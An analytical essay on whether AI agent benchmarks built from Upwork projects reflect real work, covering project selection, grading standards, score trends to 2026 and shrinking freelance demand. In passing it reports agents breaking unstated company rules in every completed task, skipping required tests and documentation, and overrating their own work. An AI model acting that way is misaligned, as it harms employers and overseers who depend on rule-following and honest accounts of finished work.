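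Only 484 of the 6,000 invited developers completed the survey, which ran in the summer of 2024 during a security push at Microsoft. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, if coding is anywhere near 11% of the job, a benchmark project like the museum's chart mostly tests about a ninth of the week's work, and an agent that could write every new feature perfectly would automate only that ninth.

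Leaving out work with colleagues should therefore make platform scores higher than in-firm scores, because current agents are much better at writing code than at getting departments to agree on what it should do. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, partly because contact with colleagues is often already remote. In the O\*NET data, 61% of developers say they don't work near other people, so much of their teamwork presumably goes through messages and calls that an agent could also use. Designers are less remote, with 47% reporting face-to-face discussions every day.

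Second, some meetings exist only because several people share the work. If one agent wrote all the premium software, nobody would need to meet to divide it up. An employer could then automate the job without automating those meetings, so counting them as work that AI can't do would make in-firm work look harder to automate than it is.

### Logins, night calls and slow verdicts

The museum's data arrives in a folder, whereas the insurance programmer needs a login for the premium database, permission to change it and a safe place to test the change. An agent without these can't do the work, however good it is at programming. RLI excludes categories of work that depend on a client's live services, such as testing a website. This should raise agents' scores on RLI relative to their performance on in-firm work.

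Once a company gives an agent access, the effect could reverse. The agent might have the code's full history, old bug reports and years of messages, far more background than the museum's freelancer gets. But it would also have to follow the company's rules. When Huang and colleagues left the constraints out of the instructions, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke a rule in every task they completed.

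An insurance company would mind if an agent copied customers' medical records into a test file, even if nobody had told the agent not to. Employees usually know this rule from training or common sense, and nobody repeats it in each request. It can therefore be reasonable to fail an agent for breaking an unstated rule, though it may seem unfair.

Responsibility also lasts longer inside a firm. If the freelancer's code is messy but the chart works, the museum may never find out. The insurance programmer has to keep working with a messy fix and may have to explain it next year. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to the open-source projects but left out documentation and tests that the projects required. A client who sees only the finished chart would probably accept work with those omissions, but a colleague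 who maintains the code wouldn't. Platform scores should be higher for this reason too, at least when the client doesn't inspect the code.

Some faults appear too slowly for a quick inspection to find. RLI's evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes comparing an AI's result with the professional's. An insurance premium formula could pass a check that short and still lose money over the following year. RLI also excluded work such as search engine optimization, where the client has to wait to see whether it was any good. Excluding such work probably also raises the platform score.

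Quick judgments can also be harsh. Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. Such a flaw may be obvious at a glance in a 3D model or an animation, but a manager skimming the insurance programmer's status report may not notice that one paragraph is wrong, or care much. If in-firm work is acceptable whenever nobody complains, AI may do better there than it does with RLI's evaluators.

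### The easy part of an office week

Most of these differences suggest that platform scores overstate how well AI would do on work inside firms. But that conclusion depends on the tasks being otherwise equally difficult, and they may not be. A lot of office work is short, routine and text-based. Current models are good at writing messages, meeting summaries and status reports like the insurance programmer's.

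Routine work is part of both software development and design. O\*NET lists preparing reports and correspondence about projects among developers' core tasks, and rates it about as important as modifying existing software. For designers, it lists keeping an archive of images and writing instructions for the people who prepare layouts for printing. An employed designer may spend the morning changing the date on a poster and sending it to the printer. A client is unlikely to hire a freelancer for that, and it is much easier than the product animation a client might commission from a freelancer with the same job title.

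RLI contains a lot of commissioned work of that harder kind, and its largest categories include video, 3D modeling, game development and architecture. The agents' failures in 2025 included robotic voice-overs, an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Mazeika and colleagues found that the agents did better when the main difficulty was processing text or creating images, and their successes included report writing. They also cite a benchmark of tasks common to many professions, including writing and administrative work, on which models were already near human parity. If employees spend enough time on tasks like these, RLI could understate what AI can do inside firms.

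None of these studies compares the two kinds of work directly. Researchers could do so by giving the same agents a sample of freelancers' projects and a sample of employees' tasks from the same occupation, and grading both by the same standard. They would also have to decide whether to weight the employees' tasks by number or by hours, since routine work makes up a large share of the tasks in a week but a smaller share of the hours.

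Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurance programmer handles 60 messages and short updates at five minutes each, plus five larger tasks at seven hours each, and that an agent could do 54 of the short items and one of the large ones. The agent could then do 85% of the items (55 of 65), about double RLI's top score of 41.3%, but only 29% of the work measured in hours (11.5 of 40), well below that score.

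## How benchmark builders choose and filter platform projects

A benchmark drawn from Upwork could misrepresent remote work even if Upwork itself contained a fair sample of it. Benchmark builders keep only projects that an agent can finish alone and that a stranger can grade. Some also choose projects partly by how well they expect AI to do.

### From 64 categories to 240 projects

To build RLI, Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and removed those that didn't suit a standardized test. They don't estimate how each exclusion changed the score, so the last column of this table is a rough guess based on what agents do well and badly.

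| Excluded work | Example | Likely effect on RLI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Needs physical labor | Local photography | Raises it |
| Open-ended roles | Long-term contractor positions | Raises it |
| Needs a team | Project management | Raises it |
| Needs contact with the client | Tutoring | Unclear |
| Uses the client's live systems | Testing a client's website | Raises it |
| Collects data from small websites or those that forbid bots | Copying listings from a local directory | Lowers it slightly |
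| Takes time to judge | Search engine optimization | Raises it |
| AI can already do much of it | Content writing | Lowers it |
| Contains personal information | Most legal work | Unclear |
| Evaluators can't view it in a web browser | Desktop applications | Lowers it |

(Language tutoring and interpretation is nevertheless one of the final categories, presumably because some tutors sold written teaching materials.)

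The paper's counts differ slightly, but too little to matter much. The main text gives 43 eligible categories and an appendix gives 45, but the appendix names 18 excluded categories, which would leave 46. The main text also lists 207 projects from the eligible categories, 7 that the team bought in other categories or commissioned, and 33 that it found online. These add up to 247, but the benchmark has 240.

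Mazeika and colleagues posted a job in each eligible category, recruited 358 freelancers and bought 550 of their past projects for between $15 and $200 each. If 207 of those passed review, reviewers rejected about 60%. Some rejected projects lacked information that an agent would need, and others used file formats that the evaluation website couldn't display. The team doesn't report how many projects failed for each reason.

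The range of work also narrowed to 23 categories, about half of those in which the team had advertised. Bookkeeping, financial planning, virtual assistance, civil engineering and all five categories of IT and networking aren't among the 18 exclusions, yet none appears in the final list. Either nobody sold a usable project in these categories or the reviewers rejected every one. Mazeika and colleagues write that filtering "slightly shifted" the distribution of projects, which seems to understate the change.

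For the projects they kept, the reviewers rewrote each brief under three standard headings, asked freelancers for sharper versions of blurry images, and replaced real company names with invented ones. The clearer briefs and images probably helped the agents a little, since clients don't always send tidy instructions and good photographs.

RLI also required every human result to be good enough for a reasonable client to accept, so its human success rate is 100% by construction. Real freelancers sometimes misunderstand a brief or abandon a job, but those jobs couldn't enter the benchmark. Many of them would probably have been hard for AI too, so leaving them out may raise the automation rate. But comparing an agent's 41.3% with the human 100% holds the agent to a higher standard than real freelancers meet.

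### Leaving out what AI could already do

Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing for a different reason from the other categories. They explain that AI could already do many content writing projects, which therefore "would not provide much information". This is *selection on the outcome*, which here means choosing projects partly by whether AI can already do them. They also excluded business writing and marketing copywriting.

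Dropping projects that AI can already complete is a reasonable way to build a test that will still be useful in two years. But it makes RLI's automation rate too low when people read it as the share of freelance work that AI can do.

The selection was fairly mild. The team excluded whole categories, but it did not use model success to remove individual projects from the categories it kept. RLI still contains some writing, such as reports.

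Even so, the effect could have been large when scores were low. Suppose the excluded writing would have made up 15% of the benchmark and AI could do 90% of it throughout (both numbers are invented).

| | RLI score | Score with writing included |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 15.6% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 48.6% |

In this example, with writing excluded, the 2025 score is about one-sixth of what it would otherwise be, while the 2026 score is only modestly too low. The exclusion therefore exaggerates progress. RLI's top score rose more than sixteenfold between the two dates, but with writing included it would have risen about threefold, because AI was already good at the writing when the benchmark began. Removing work that AI has already mastered will distort any benchmark in a similar way.

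### The projects freelancers chose to sell

Within each category, the freelancers decided which of their past projects to offer. They had completed an average of 89 jobs on Upwork, and Mazeika and colleagues bought one or two projects from each. Nobody knows how the freelancers chose, but they surely didn't choose at random.

A freelancer offered about $41 for an old project would probably choose one with all its files in a single folder and no confidentiality agreement. Most people would also prefer to share their best work rather than a rushed job for a difficult client.

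Judging by the averages in the paper, the sellers may have chosen jobs of ordinary length that paid unusually well. They had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $263 and 26 hours per job. The average RLI project took a similar 28.9 hours but cost $633, more than twice as much. Without the most expensive project, at $22,500, the average would still be about $535. The comparison is rough, because some RLI projects came from other people and some of the prices are professionals' estimates of what the work would cost.

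Selecting projects this way could raise or lower an agent's score. A project with complete files and a clear brief is easier for an agent. But RLI's evaluators compare the agent's result with the freelancer's, so a freelancer who sells a showpiece sets a higher standard than one who sells an average job. The 33 projects from outside Upwork also set a higher standard, because the researchers picked them as examples of high-quality work.

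### Does RLI match the rest of Upwork?

The evidence that RLI is representative comes from two comparisons with Upwork. In one, Mazeika and colleagues picked 60 freelancers at random, analyzed 275 of their finished jobs, and found that completion times matched those in RLI.

A random sample of freelancers isn't quite a random sample of jobs, particularly when each freelancer contributes four or five jobs. The data on hours may be a bigger problem, because Upwork generally records hours on hourly contracts but not on fixed-price ones. The comparison group may therefore consist mainly of hourly work, while RLI was designed to exclude open-ended roles. RLI's own times are freelancers' recollections and are missing for 16% of its projects.

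The other comparison, of the mix of work, is much less convincing. Mazeika and colleagues asked a language model to sort RLI's projects into software, research and writing, or anything else. To estimate the mix on Upwork, they gave the model the names of Upwork's categories instead of a sample of jobs. Chemical engineering therefore counts as much as web development, regardless of how many people hire for each.

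They note that the actual jobs are "more skewed toward software tasks" than this estimate suggests. The difference could be large, since web, mobile and software development makes up 12 of the 64 categories (19%) but had a 43% share in the Online Labour Index by 2021.

The comparison shows that Upwork offers many kinds of work besides coding and writing and that RLI covers more of them than earlier benchmarks did, but not that RLI contains them in the same proportions as Upwork. If RLI has too little software work, which current models are good at, its score underestimates their performance on Upwork projects as a whole.

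### UpBench's simple jobs

For *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose jobs that were practical to test, and they acknowledge that the sample doesn't mirror the marketplace. Upwork's researchers could have drawn a random sample, without relying on what freelancers offered to sell, because the company has a complete record of the jobs on its site.

They began with completed jobs that had a fixed price, a single milestone and a verified payment. Expert freelancers then checked that each post contained everything needed to do the work and didn't identify the client. This left 322 jobs.

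Upwork says it wanted to give agents "a fair chance of successfully completing" the jobs, so it kept only simple ones, 90% of which had budgets between $10 and $200. It intentionally left out open-ended and highly complex jobs, which it considers unsuitable for AI agents but "typical of the vast majority of work conducted on Upwork".

UpBench's builders also selected on the outcome, but they raised the score by removing work they expected AI to fail, whereas RLI's builders lowered it by removing a kind of work because AI could do much of it. By Upwork's account, UpBench therefore omits most of the site's work.

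The choice suited Upwork's aim of studying how much agents improve with human help. If every job had been far too hard for the agents, feedback would have made no difference. On their first attempts, agents using Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, compared with 19.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.6% for GPT-5. After a freelancer commented on the failed work and the agents tried again, the completion rates rose to 51.2%, 32.3% and 33.5%, respectively.

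Yi and colleagues didn't test a second attempt without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt alone. Either way, the result suggests that excluding contact with clients can put agents at a disadvantage. A client who receives a logo in the wrong color will usually ask the freelancer to change it, while an RLI agent that makes the same mistake fails the project.

### SWE-Lancer's single client

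SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's software benchmark, has many more jobs than RLI or UpBench but far fewer clients. All of its more than 1,400 jobs come from one company, Expensify, and involve the code of its expense-tracking app. Expensify publishes that code and pays freelancers through Upwork to fix bugs or add features. In nearly half of the tasks, the model chooses between freelancers' proposals for a job, and in the rest it writes the code.

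The 1,400 jobs in this sample are worth $1 million in total, but they all come from Expensify, so they don't represent freelance programming broadly. A model that happens to be good at the kind of code Expensify uses will do well on hundreds of jobs at once. Adding 50 jobs from 50 other clients would do more to fix this than adding a thousand more from Expensify.

On the other hand, employed programmers commonly work on one large program. In that respect SWE-Lancer resembles in-firm work more than RLI does, since most RLI projects start from a brief and a folder of files. But it resembles the work of only one firm, which is unusual in making its code public.

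### Why GPT-5 scored 1.7% on RLI and 19.6% on UpBench

Two of the same models took both RLI and UpBench in 2025, with very different results.

| | RLI | UpBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 19.9% |
| Price of projects | Median $200, mean $633 | 90% between $10 and $200 |
| Largest kinds of work | Video, 3D modeling, graphic design, games, audio, architecture | Engineering, sales and marketing, accounting, writing |
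| Standard for success | At least as good as the freelancer's result | Meets every critical and important criterion |
| Agents' tools | Command line; image, speech and video generation | Reading attachments and saving files |

GPT-5 completed 4 of RLI's 240 projects and 63 of UpBench's 322. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Both benchmarks take most or all of their projects from Upwork, so the difference must come from how the builders selected the projects or how they ran the tests.

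Differences in tools can't explain the gap, because UpBench's agents were worse equipped. They had no web access, and without it an agent can only fail or invent answers on two of the five sample jobs that Upwork publishes. One is to make a spreadsheet of every bank branch listed on a website, and the other is to find the names and email addresses of marketing managers at US app companies. With better tools, UpBench's agents would probably have scored higher, which would have widened the gap.

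RLI's exclusion of writing doesn't explain the gap either. GPT-5 completed about 14% of UpBench's 43 writing jobs, below its average for the whole benchmark, so removing them would raise its score slightly, to about 20%.

That 14% is surprisingly low for work that RLI's builders had excluded as too easy, and UpBench's rubrics may be part of the reason. In one sample job, a client wants a medical blog post and promises to supply the topic later, but the rubric requires the title "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat". An agent could comply if it saw the rubric or found the title in an attachment, but a good article under another title would fail.

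#### How the graders differed

Mistakes by RLI's evaluators could explain only part of the gap. Two RLI researchers rechecked 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found none in which an evaluator had wrongly rejected the AI's work. From this, Mazeika and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that such mistakes affect no more than 5.8% of comparisons. Even if the rate were that high for GPT-5, its true RLI score would be about 7%, well below 19.6%.

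The grading standard is a more plausible explanation. Yi and colleagues told the freelancers who wrote UpBench's criteria to make each one checkable within a minute or two and to avoid subjective words such as "professional". A deliverable had to pass every important criterion, but it didn't have to look good. In RLI, poor quality was the most common problem, affecting 45.6% of the AI results. A clumsy logo with the right words in the right file format might pass UpBench but fail RLI.

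Benchmark scores can depend heavily on the grader. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace RLI's human evaluators with an AI judge, it adjusted the judge to match human scores for older models, then used it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%.

One reason was that the judge didn't inspect files carefully enough. GPT-5.5 had illustrated one architecture project with an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A grader would notice this only by opening the 3D model.

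The AI judge nearly tripled a score even though the projects, the model and the submitted work were the same, so a more lenient standard could account for a good part of the difference between UpBench and RLI. That increase isn't a direct estimate of the effect of UpBench's rubrics, because UpBench used human graders.

#### How the projects differed

Project selection probably matters at least as much. UpBench leaves out design and creative work, a category that supplies several of the largest kinds of work in RLI. RLI has no civil or electrical engineering projects, which are prominent in UpBench's largest category. The two benchmarks share some kinds of work, such as web development, data analysis and translation, but these make up a small part of each.

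Most UpBench attachments are images, PDFs, documents and spreadsheets, and many of the jobs require only text or a table in return. RLI's agents often had to produce video, audio or 3D models and then check their own work. In 2025 they did both poorly. They submitted empty or corrupted files in 17.6% of cases and incomplete work in 35.7%, failures that a reasonable checklist would have caught.

Scores within UpBench also vary greatly by category. GPT-5 completed about half of the software and data science jobs but only 6% or 7% of those in administration and in sales and marketing. Missing web access explains some of the gap. Still, with differences this large for the same agent, RLI's concentration on design and video could easily produce a score far below UpBench's.

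UpBench's preference for simple jobs should widen the gap further. It is hard to say by how much, because a job's price and length are poor predictors of its difficulty for AI. The agents probably benefited more from getting jobs that an expert had confirmed could be done without asking the client any substantial questions.

The choice of projects probably explains most of the gap, and the grading standard much of the rest. Researchers can't properly separate the two using the published results, but they could get closer by grading RLI's existing deliverables with UpBench-style checklists. The further GPT-5's score rose from about 2% towards 15%, the more of the gap would be due to grading rather than the choice of projects.

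The share of work on Upwork that GPT-5 could do in 2025 may not lie between the two scores, 2% and 20%, because both samples are biased by selection on the outcome, in opposite directions. Neither benchmark includes much open-ended work, on which GPT-5 might have done even worse than it did on RLI. With web access, it might have done much better than 20% on simple jobs.

### RLI's scores from 2025 to 2026

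Models have improved enormously since then. The table gives RLI's main results, with the number of successes implied by each percentage of 240 projects.

| Reported | Model or agent | Successes | Automation rate | Maximum budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $30 |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | $50 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | $50 |
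| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | $150 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% | – |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% | – |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | – |

Agents worked on the same projects in 2025 and in the July 2026 results, but under different conditions. In 2025 they spent an average of $2.34 on each project, so the $30 limit hardly mattered. Some agents had a default time limit of an hour. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and provided a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. Agents could use more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound.

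The Center also added a second agent to act as a demanding client. This agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and asked for revisions until it accepted the work or the money ran out. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and the Center found the second agent especially useful.

Nobody can separate the effect of these changes from the improvement in the models, because Scale Labs' leaderboard lists no model under both the old and the new conditions. But the July results suggest that the model matters a lot. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same software and the same critic. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but that was partly because it cost more to run.

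Better conditions don't make the later scores unfair, because a company that wants to automate a project will give its agent the right programs and let it check its work. The 2025 scores may therefore have underestimated what AI could do. But the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects higher spending as well as progress in models and software. The $150 limit is also close to what many of the freelancers charged, since half of the projects cost $200 or less. RLI has a separate cost index that accounts for the price of the AI's work.

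Fable 5's score changed little when projects were missing for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The Decoder reported the first published figure, 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted testing after 218 projects, so the figure corresponds to 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Its final score of 15.8% implies that it completed three of them, a similar rate to before.

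Losing 9% of the projects changed the score by only 0.3 percentage points, because the missing projects were spread across fields and levels of difficulty. Content writing might have made up a similar share of the benchmark, but the builders excluded it because AI was good at it, so leaving it out could have changed the score much more.

The biggest jump came on November 9, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, more than double that of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's table doesn't list the budgets or the software around the models, so the figures may not be directly comparable with those from July. Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, although Anthropic used an even higher setting for one coding test in the same table. The other three models in the November comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, so if they had similar tools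 and budgets, most of Fable 5.2's lead must come from the model itself.

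## How the pool of platform projects changes as clients use AI

All of RLI's scores since October 2025 come from the same set of projects, but the work that clients post on Upwork changes. Someone who gets a usable product description from a chatbot has no reason to hire a freelancer for it, so the project is never posted and can't be included in a later benchmark. As clients learn what AI can do, the sampling frame tends to lose the work that AI does best.

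Suppose clients post 100 projects a month and AI could do 40 of them. Clients realize this about 30 of the 40 and stop posting them. A benchmark builder who then draws a new sample has 70 projects to choose from, and AI can do 10 of them. The automation rate has dropped from 40% to 14%, although AI has not got any worse.

If AI can do a share *a* of the original projects, and clients withdraw a share *d*, all of it work AI can do, a fresh sample will give an automation rate of (*a* − *d*) / (1 − *d*). For example, if AI can do 40 of 100 projects, the rate is 14% when clients withdraw 30 of those 40 and 33% when they withdraw 10. The score can also stay low for years while AI improves. If AI learned to do another 20 of the 70 projects left after the larger withdrawal, and clients stopped posting 20 more that it could do, the next sample would give 10 out of 50, or 20%, even though AI could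 do 60 of the original 100.

Clients also withdraw some projects that AI can't do alone. For example, a company might hire a freelancer to translate its brochure because an employee's time would cost more. If the employee can start from a machine translation, the work might take only an hour, so the company does it in-house even if the uncorrected translation is too clumsy to print. If 10 of the 30 missing projects were of this kind, AI could still do 20 of the remaining 70, and the fresh sample would give 29%.

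### Fixed and updated baskets

Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar choice between old and new samples. A fixed basket, such as everything households bought in 2020, shows how the cost of the same goods changes. But it gradually becomes outdated as people buy different things, and it misses the savings shoppers make by switching to whatever has become cheaper. Updating the basket helps, provided the statisticians price the old and new baskets at the same date so they can separate changes in prices from changes in what people buy.

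Mazeika and colleagues treat RLI as a fixed basket and measure how much cheaper AI has made it. They call the percentage reduction *autoflation*:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*

*H* is the cost of the human's work on a project, *A* is the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, and Σ is the sum over all projects. If every AI failed at a project, *A* counts as infinite, so the project still costs *H*.

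For example, a basket might contain a $100 logo, a $300 website and a $600 animation. One AI makes an acceptable logo for $5, another makes an acceptable website for $20, and no AI makes an acceptable animation. The basket now costs $625 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 37.5%. If a single agent had done both the logo and the website, its automation rate would be 67%.

The two measures can differ in other ways. If an agent successfully completes a job for $150 that a freelancer did for $120, the automation rate rises but autoflation does not. Because autoflation uses the cheapest successful attempt by any agent, testing another agent can never lower it.

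Autoflation probably overstates what a client would save, because the client doesn't know in advance which projects AI will get right. If the failed animation cost $30 and checking all three results took $50 of someone's time, the saving in the example would fall from $375 to $295. (On the other hand, the human prices are mostly a few years old and Mazeika and colleagues didn't adjust them for inflation, which makes the saving look a little too small.)

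In October 2025, autoflation was close to zero. The successes of all the agents tested were worth a total of $6,626 out of $143,991, so autoflation could not have exceeded 4.6% even if the AI had cost nothing and no two agents had succeeded at the same project.

Yi and colleagues take the opposite approach with UpBench and plan to refresh its jobs regularly to keep up with changes in online work. UpBench will then be especially sensitive to which jobs clients stop posting, since its jobs are simple and cheap. If its scores stall in a later edition, the models may have stopped improving, or clients may have stopped paying people for the jobs that models could do.

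The comparison with inflation fails here. When a food becomes cheaper, shoppers buy more of it, and it gets more weight in an updated basket. When AI makes product descriptions cheaper, people probably order more of them too, but from a chatbot, so the descriptions disappear from Upwork. A statistics office would have the same problem if it updated its music basket using only record shops. By 2015, the basket would have included a lot of vinyl for collectors but no streaming.

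A fixed set of projects measures how much of the work clients used to buy could now be done by AI, which makes it better for measuring progress in AI. A refreshed set measures how much of the work clients still buy could be done by AI, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to become a freelance animator. A fixed set can also leak into training data, which is why RLI keeps most of its projects private, and it never includes new kinds of work.

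Builders could answer both questions by testing the same agent on an old sample and a new one in the same month. In the example above, the agent would score 40% on the old projects and 14% on the new ones, and the difference would have to come from the projects. Upwork could do this most easily because it has records of jobs from before ChatGPT.

### What clients stopped buying

The first studies of this effect compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) followed 92,547 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After the release, writers, proofreaders and copy editors got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than they would have if their jobs and earnings had followed the same trend as other occupations.

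Demirci, Hannane and Zhu counted job posts instead, nearly 1.4 million of them. They found a much larger drop, with posts for writing, coding and other work that seemed easy to automate falling 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skill. Among the posts that remained, clients' budgets for the affected kinds of work rose by 5.71% and the number of skills they asked for rose by 2.18%, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. This is what you would expect if the simplest and cheapest jobs disappeared first. Audio and video editing, which resembles much of the work in RLI, hardly changed.

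Those results show how clients reacted to models that are now very old. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) covers a longer period, from January 2021 to March 2026, using data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts. Siddiq and Zhang scored each category of work's exposure to AI by the share of tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in translation, the most exposed category, fell by 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. In the last four quarters of the data, the difference was 9.6%.

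A loss of that size would distort a new sample only moderately. If AI could originally do 40% of the projects in a category, and the missing 9.6% were all projects it could do, its score on the new sample would be 34%.

The true loss is probably larger. Siddiq and Zhang included only freelancers who had won a contract in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026, so anyone who closed their account before then is missing. Their method also can't detect a decline that affects every category equally. Because they had no data on job posts, they couldn't check whether the contracts lost within a category were the easy ones.

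The total number of jobs on the marketplace does seem to be falling. Upwork reported that spending per contract rose by 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while total spending fell by about 10%, which implies about 18% fewer contracts. If AI could have done every one of the missing contracts, a score of 40% on the old pool would have fallen to 27% on the new one within a year.

Vollna, a company that tracks Upwork posts, has similar figures. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Vollna found that posts fell by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. Entry-level posts fell by 29.3%, from 106,485 to 75,268. In 2025, writing posts were down 32% and translation posts 20%.

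Demand seems to have fallen most for small contracts. According to Huxiu, Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. More than half of RLI's projects and nearly all of UpBench's cost no more than that. Fiverr, a rival platform, lost 21.9% of its active buyers in a year, but the number of clients who completed projects worth over $1,000 grew by 13%.

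The fall in job posts may have causes other than AI. IT and networking posts fell by 27% in 2025, more than translation posts, although translation is much more exposed to AI by Siddiq and Zhang's measure. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* (2026) reports that Upwork was getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google search. Posts fall both when clients never find the site and when they use a chatbot instead, but only the clients who use a chatbot are likely to have taken away projects that AI can do.

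The easiest work within a field also may not disappear first. Hui and colleagues found that successful, highly rated freelancers lost at least as much work as others. *Winners and losers of generative AI in the freelance job market*, the Finnish research institute Etla's summary of a study it took part in, reports that demand for writing and translation fell most for experienced workers.

These findings can be consistent with the drop in entry-level posts, because a freelancer's experience doesn't always match a project's difficulty. Siddiq and Zhang found that clients in exposed categories moved towards cheaper freelancers and that experience and credentials became less useful for predicting who got hired. A client may have paid an expert $80 an hour for a routine translation because it was hard to tell who else would do it well. With AI, a cheaper translator may be good enough, in which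 case the expert loses the job but the project stays on the platform.

The companies' own interpretations should be treated with caution. In June 2025, Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* called substitution by AI "limited and transitional" and said that the affected categories made up a very small part of spending on the site. By the summer of 2026, PYMNTS reports, Upwork had cut its revenue forecast because it assumed "a heightened pace of AI-related automation". Upwork earns money when people hire freelancers, so its warning to investors is more credible than its earlier reassurance, though AI is also a convenient explanation for disappointing results.

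### Work that exists because of AI

Some projects disappear, but AI also creates new ones. Etla reports that demand for chatbot and language-processing work almost tripled after ChatGPT's release, and that demand for freelancers rose overall. More recently, new AI work hasn't made up for the losses. Upwork says that spending on freelancers with AI skills grew by 55% to $112 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 12% of the total. Spending on everyone else must therefore have fallen by about 15%. Some of this shift could be relabeling, since a web developer who adds AI to a profile may be counted in the other group while doing the same work.

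OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects are larger than others. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main numbers. Compared with other posts in the same subcategory and month, AI-related posts had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher, but hourly rates only 1.5% higher. AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days than other hourly contracts.

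In 2025 Upwork advertised that freelancers who do AI-related work earn over 40% more an hour. The two figures measure different things, but most of that premium probably came from comparing AI specialists with people in worse-paid fields. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the impression that AI creates good freelance work, because OpenAI sells the models that many of these projects use and Upwork sells access to the freelancers who install them.

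A fixed benchmark like RLI can't include this new work, which is a reason to refresh the sample. It isn't clear whether the new projects would raise or lower the score. Setting up a chatbot is mostly programming, which suits current models, but it may also require access to the client's systems and a lot of discussion about what the chatbot should do.

Another growing kind of work, repairing or finishing AI's output, is easier to predict. Huxiu cites Upwork research from August 2026 which found that posts asking for this work had grown by 70% in a year. In software there were 8.3 times as many as in 2023. For instance, a client who might once have hired an illustrator for a whole children's book now generates the pictures and pays someone to make the main character look the same on every page.

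If that repair job entered a benchmark, an agent would probably fail it, because the client has already tried AI and is paying for the part that went wrong. The benchmark would record one failure and no successes, even though AI had drawn most of the book. Clients who post only the part AI got wrong are selecting on the outcome within a single project.

AI agents may soon do the same thing without a client's involvement. In August 2026, Upwork launched a connection that lets agents draft job posts and search for freelancers. Upwork says spending through it more than doubled from September to October, presumably from a small base. An agent that hires people only when it can't finish a task would post almost nothing that it could do itself.

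### When the freelancer uses AI too

RLI measures AI against human professionals, but many professionals now use AI. Huxiu reports that the share of Fiverr freelancers who use AI tools rose from 63% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. Upwork estimated in 2025 that 71% of AI use by its freelancers helped them with their work and 29% automated it.

Some of RLI's human results may have involved AI. Most of the projects that Mazeika and colleagues could date were finished in the previous five years, so some could be newer than ChatGPT. This doesn't affect comparisons between models, because every model is judged against the same files.

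However, refreshing the human results would raise the standard. Suppose a freelancer needed 20 hours to make a plain 3D model of a chair in 2021, but by 2026 can use AI to add realistic fabric and a short animation in the same time. An agent that makes a good plain chair would match the 2021 result but fall short of the 2026 one. This affects UpBench less because its graders use written criteria.

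Freelancers' use of AI also changes what clients pay. Upwork's example is Marcus Grimm, a marketing specialist who, according to Huxiu, cut his time per client from ten hours a week to five and went from about four clients to eight. He charges some new clients 20% more an hour. Such a client would pay for five hours at the higher rate instead of ten at the old one, a saving of 40%. Autoflation misses this kind of saving, because it compares AI working alone with the price a person charged in the past. (Grimm is one person, and Upwork had good reason to choose a success story.)

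Some easy projects that AI could do may also stay on the platform because clients hire freelancers who use AI. In an October 2024 survey of 673 Upwork clients, 66% expressed high trust in work from freelancers who use AI, compared with 26% for AI alone. A client who doesn't trust a chatbot may therefore pay a freelancer to use one and check the result.

### Do platforms give early warning?

Upwork says that its data offers "many indicators of what's at play in the broader labor market". There is good reason to expect freelance work to react to AI first. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou point out that freelance contracts are short and often cover a single task, so a client can switch to AI by not posting the next job. Employees usually have many duties, only some of which AI can do, and employers are slow to change permanent contracts. The economists also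 warn that results for freelancers may not carry over to traditional employment.

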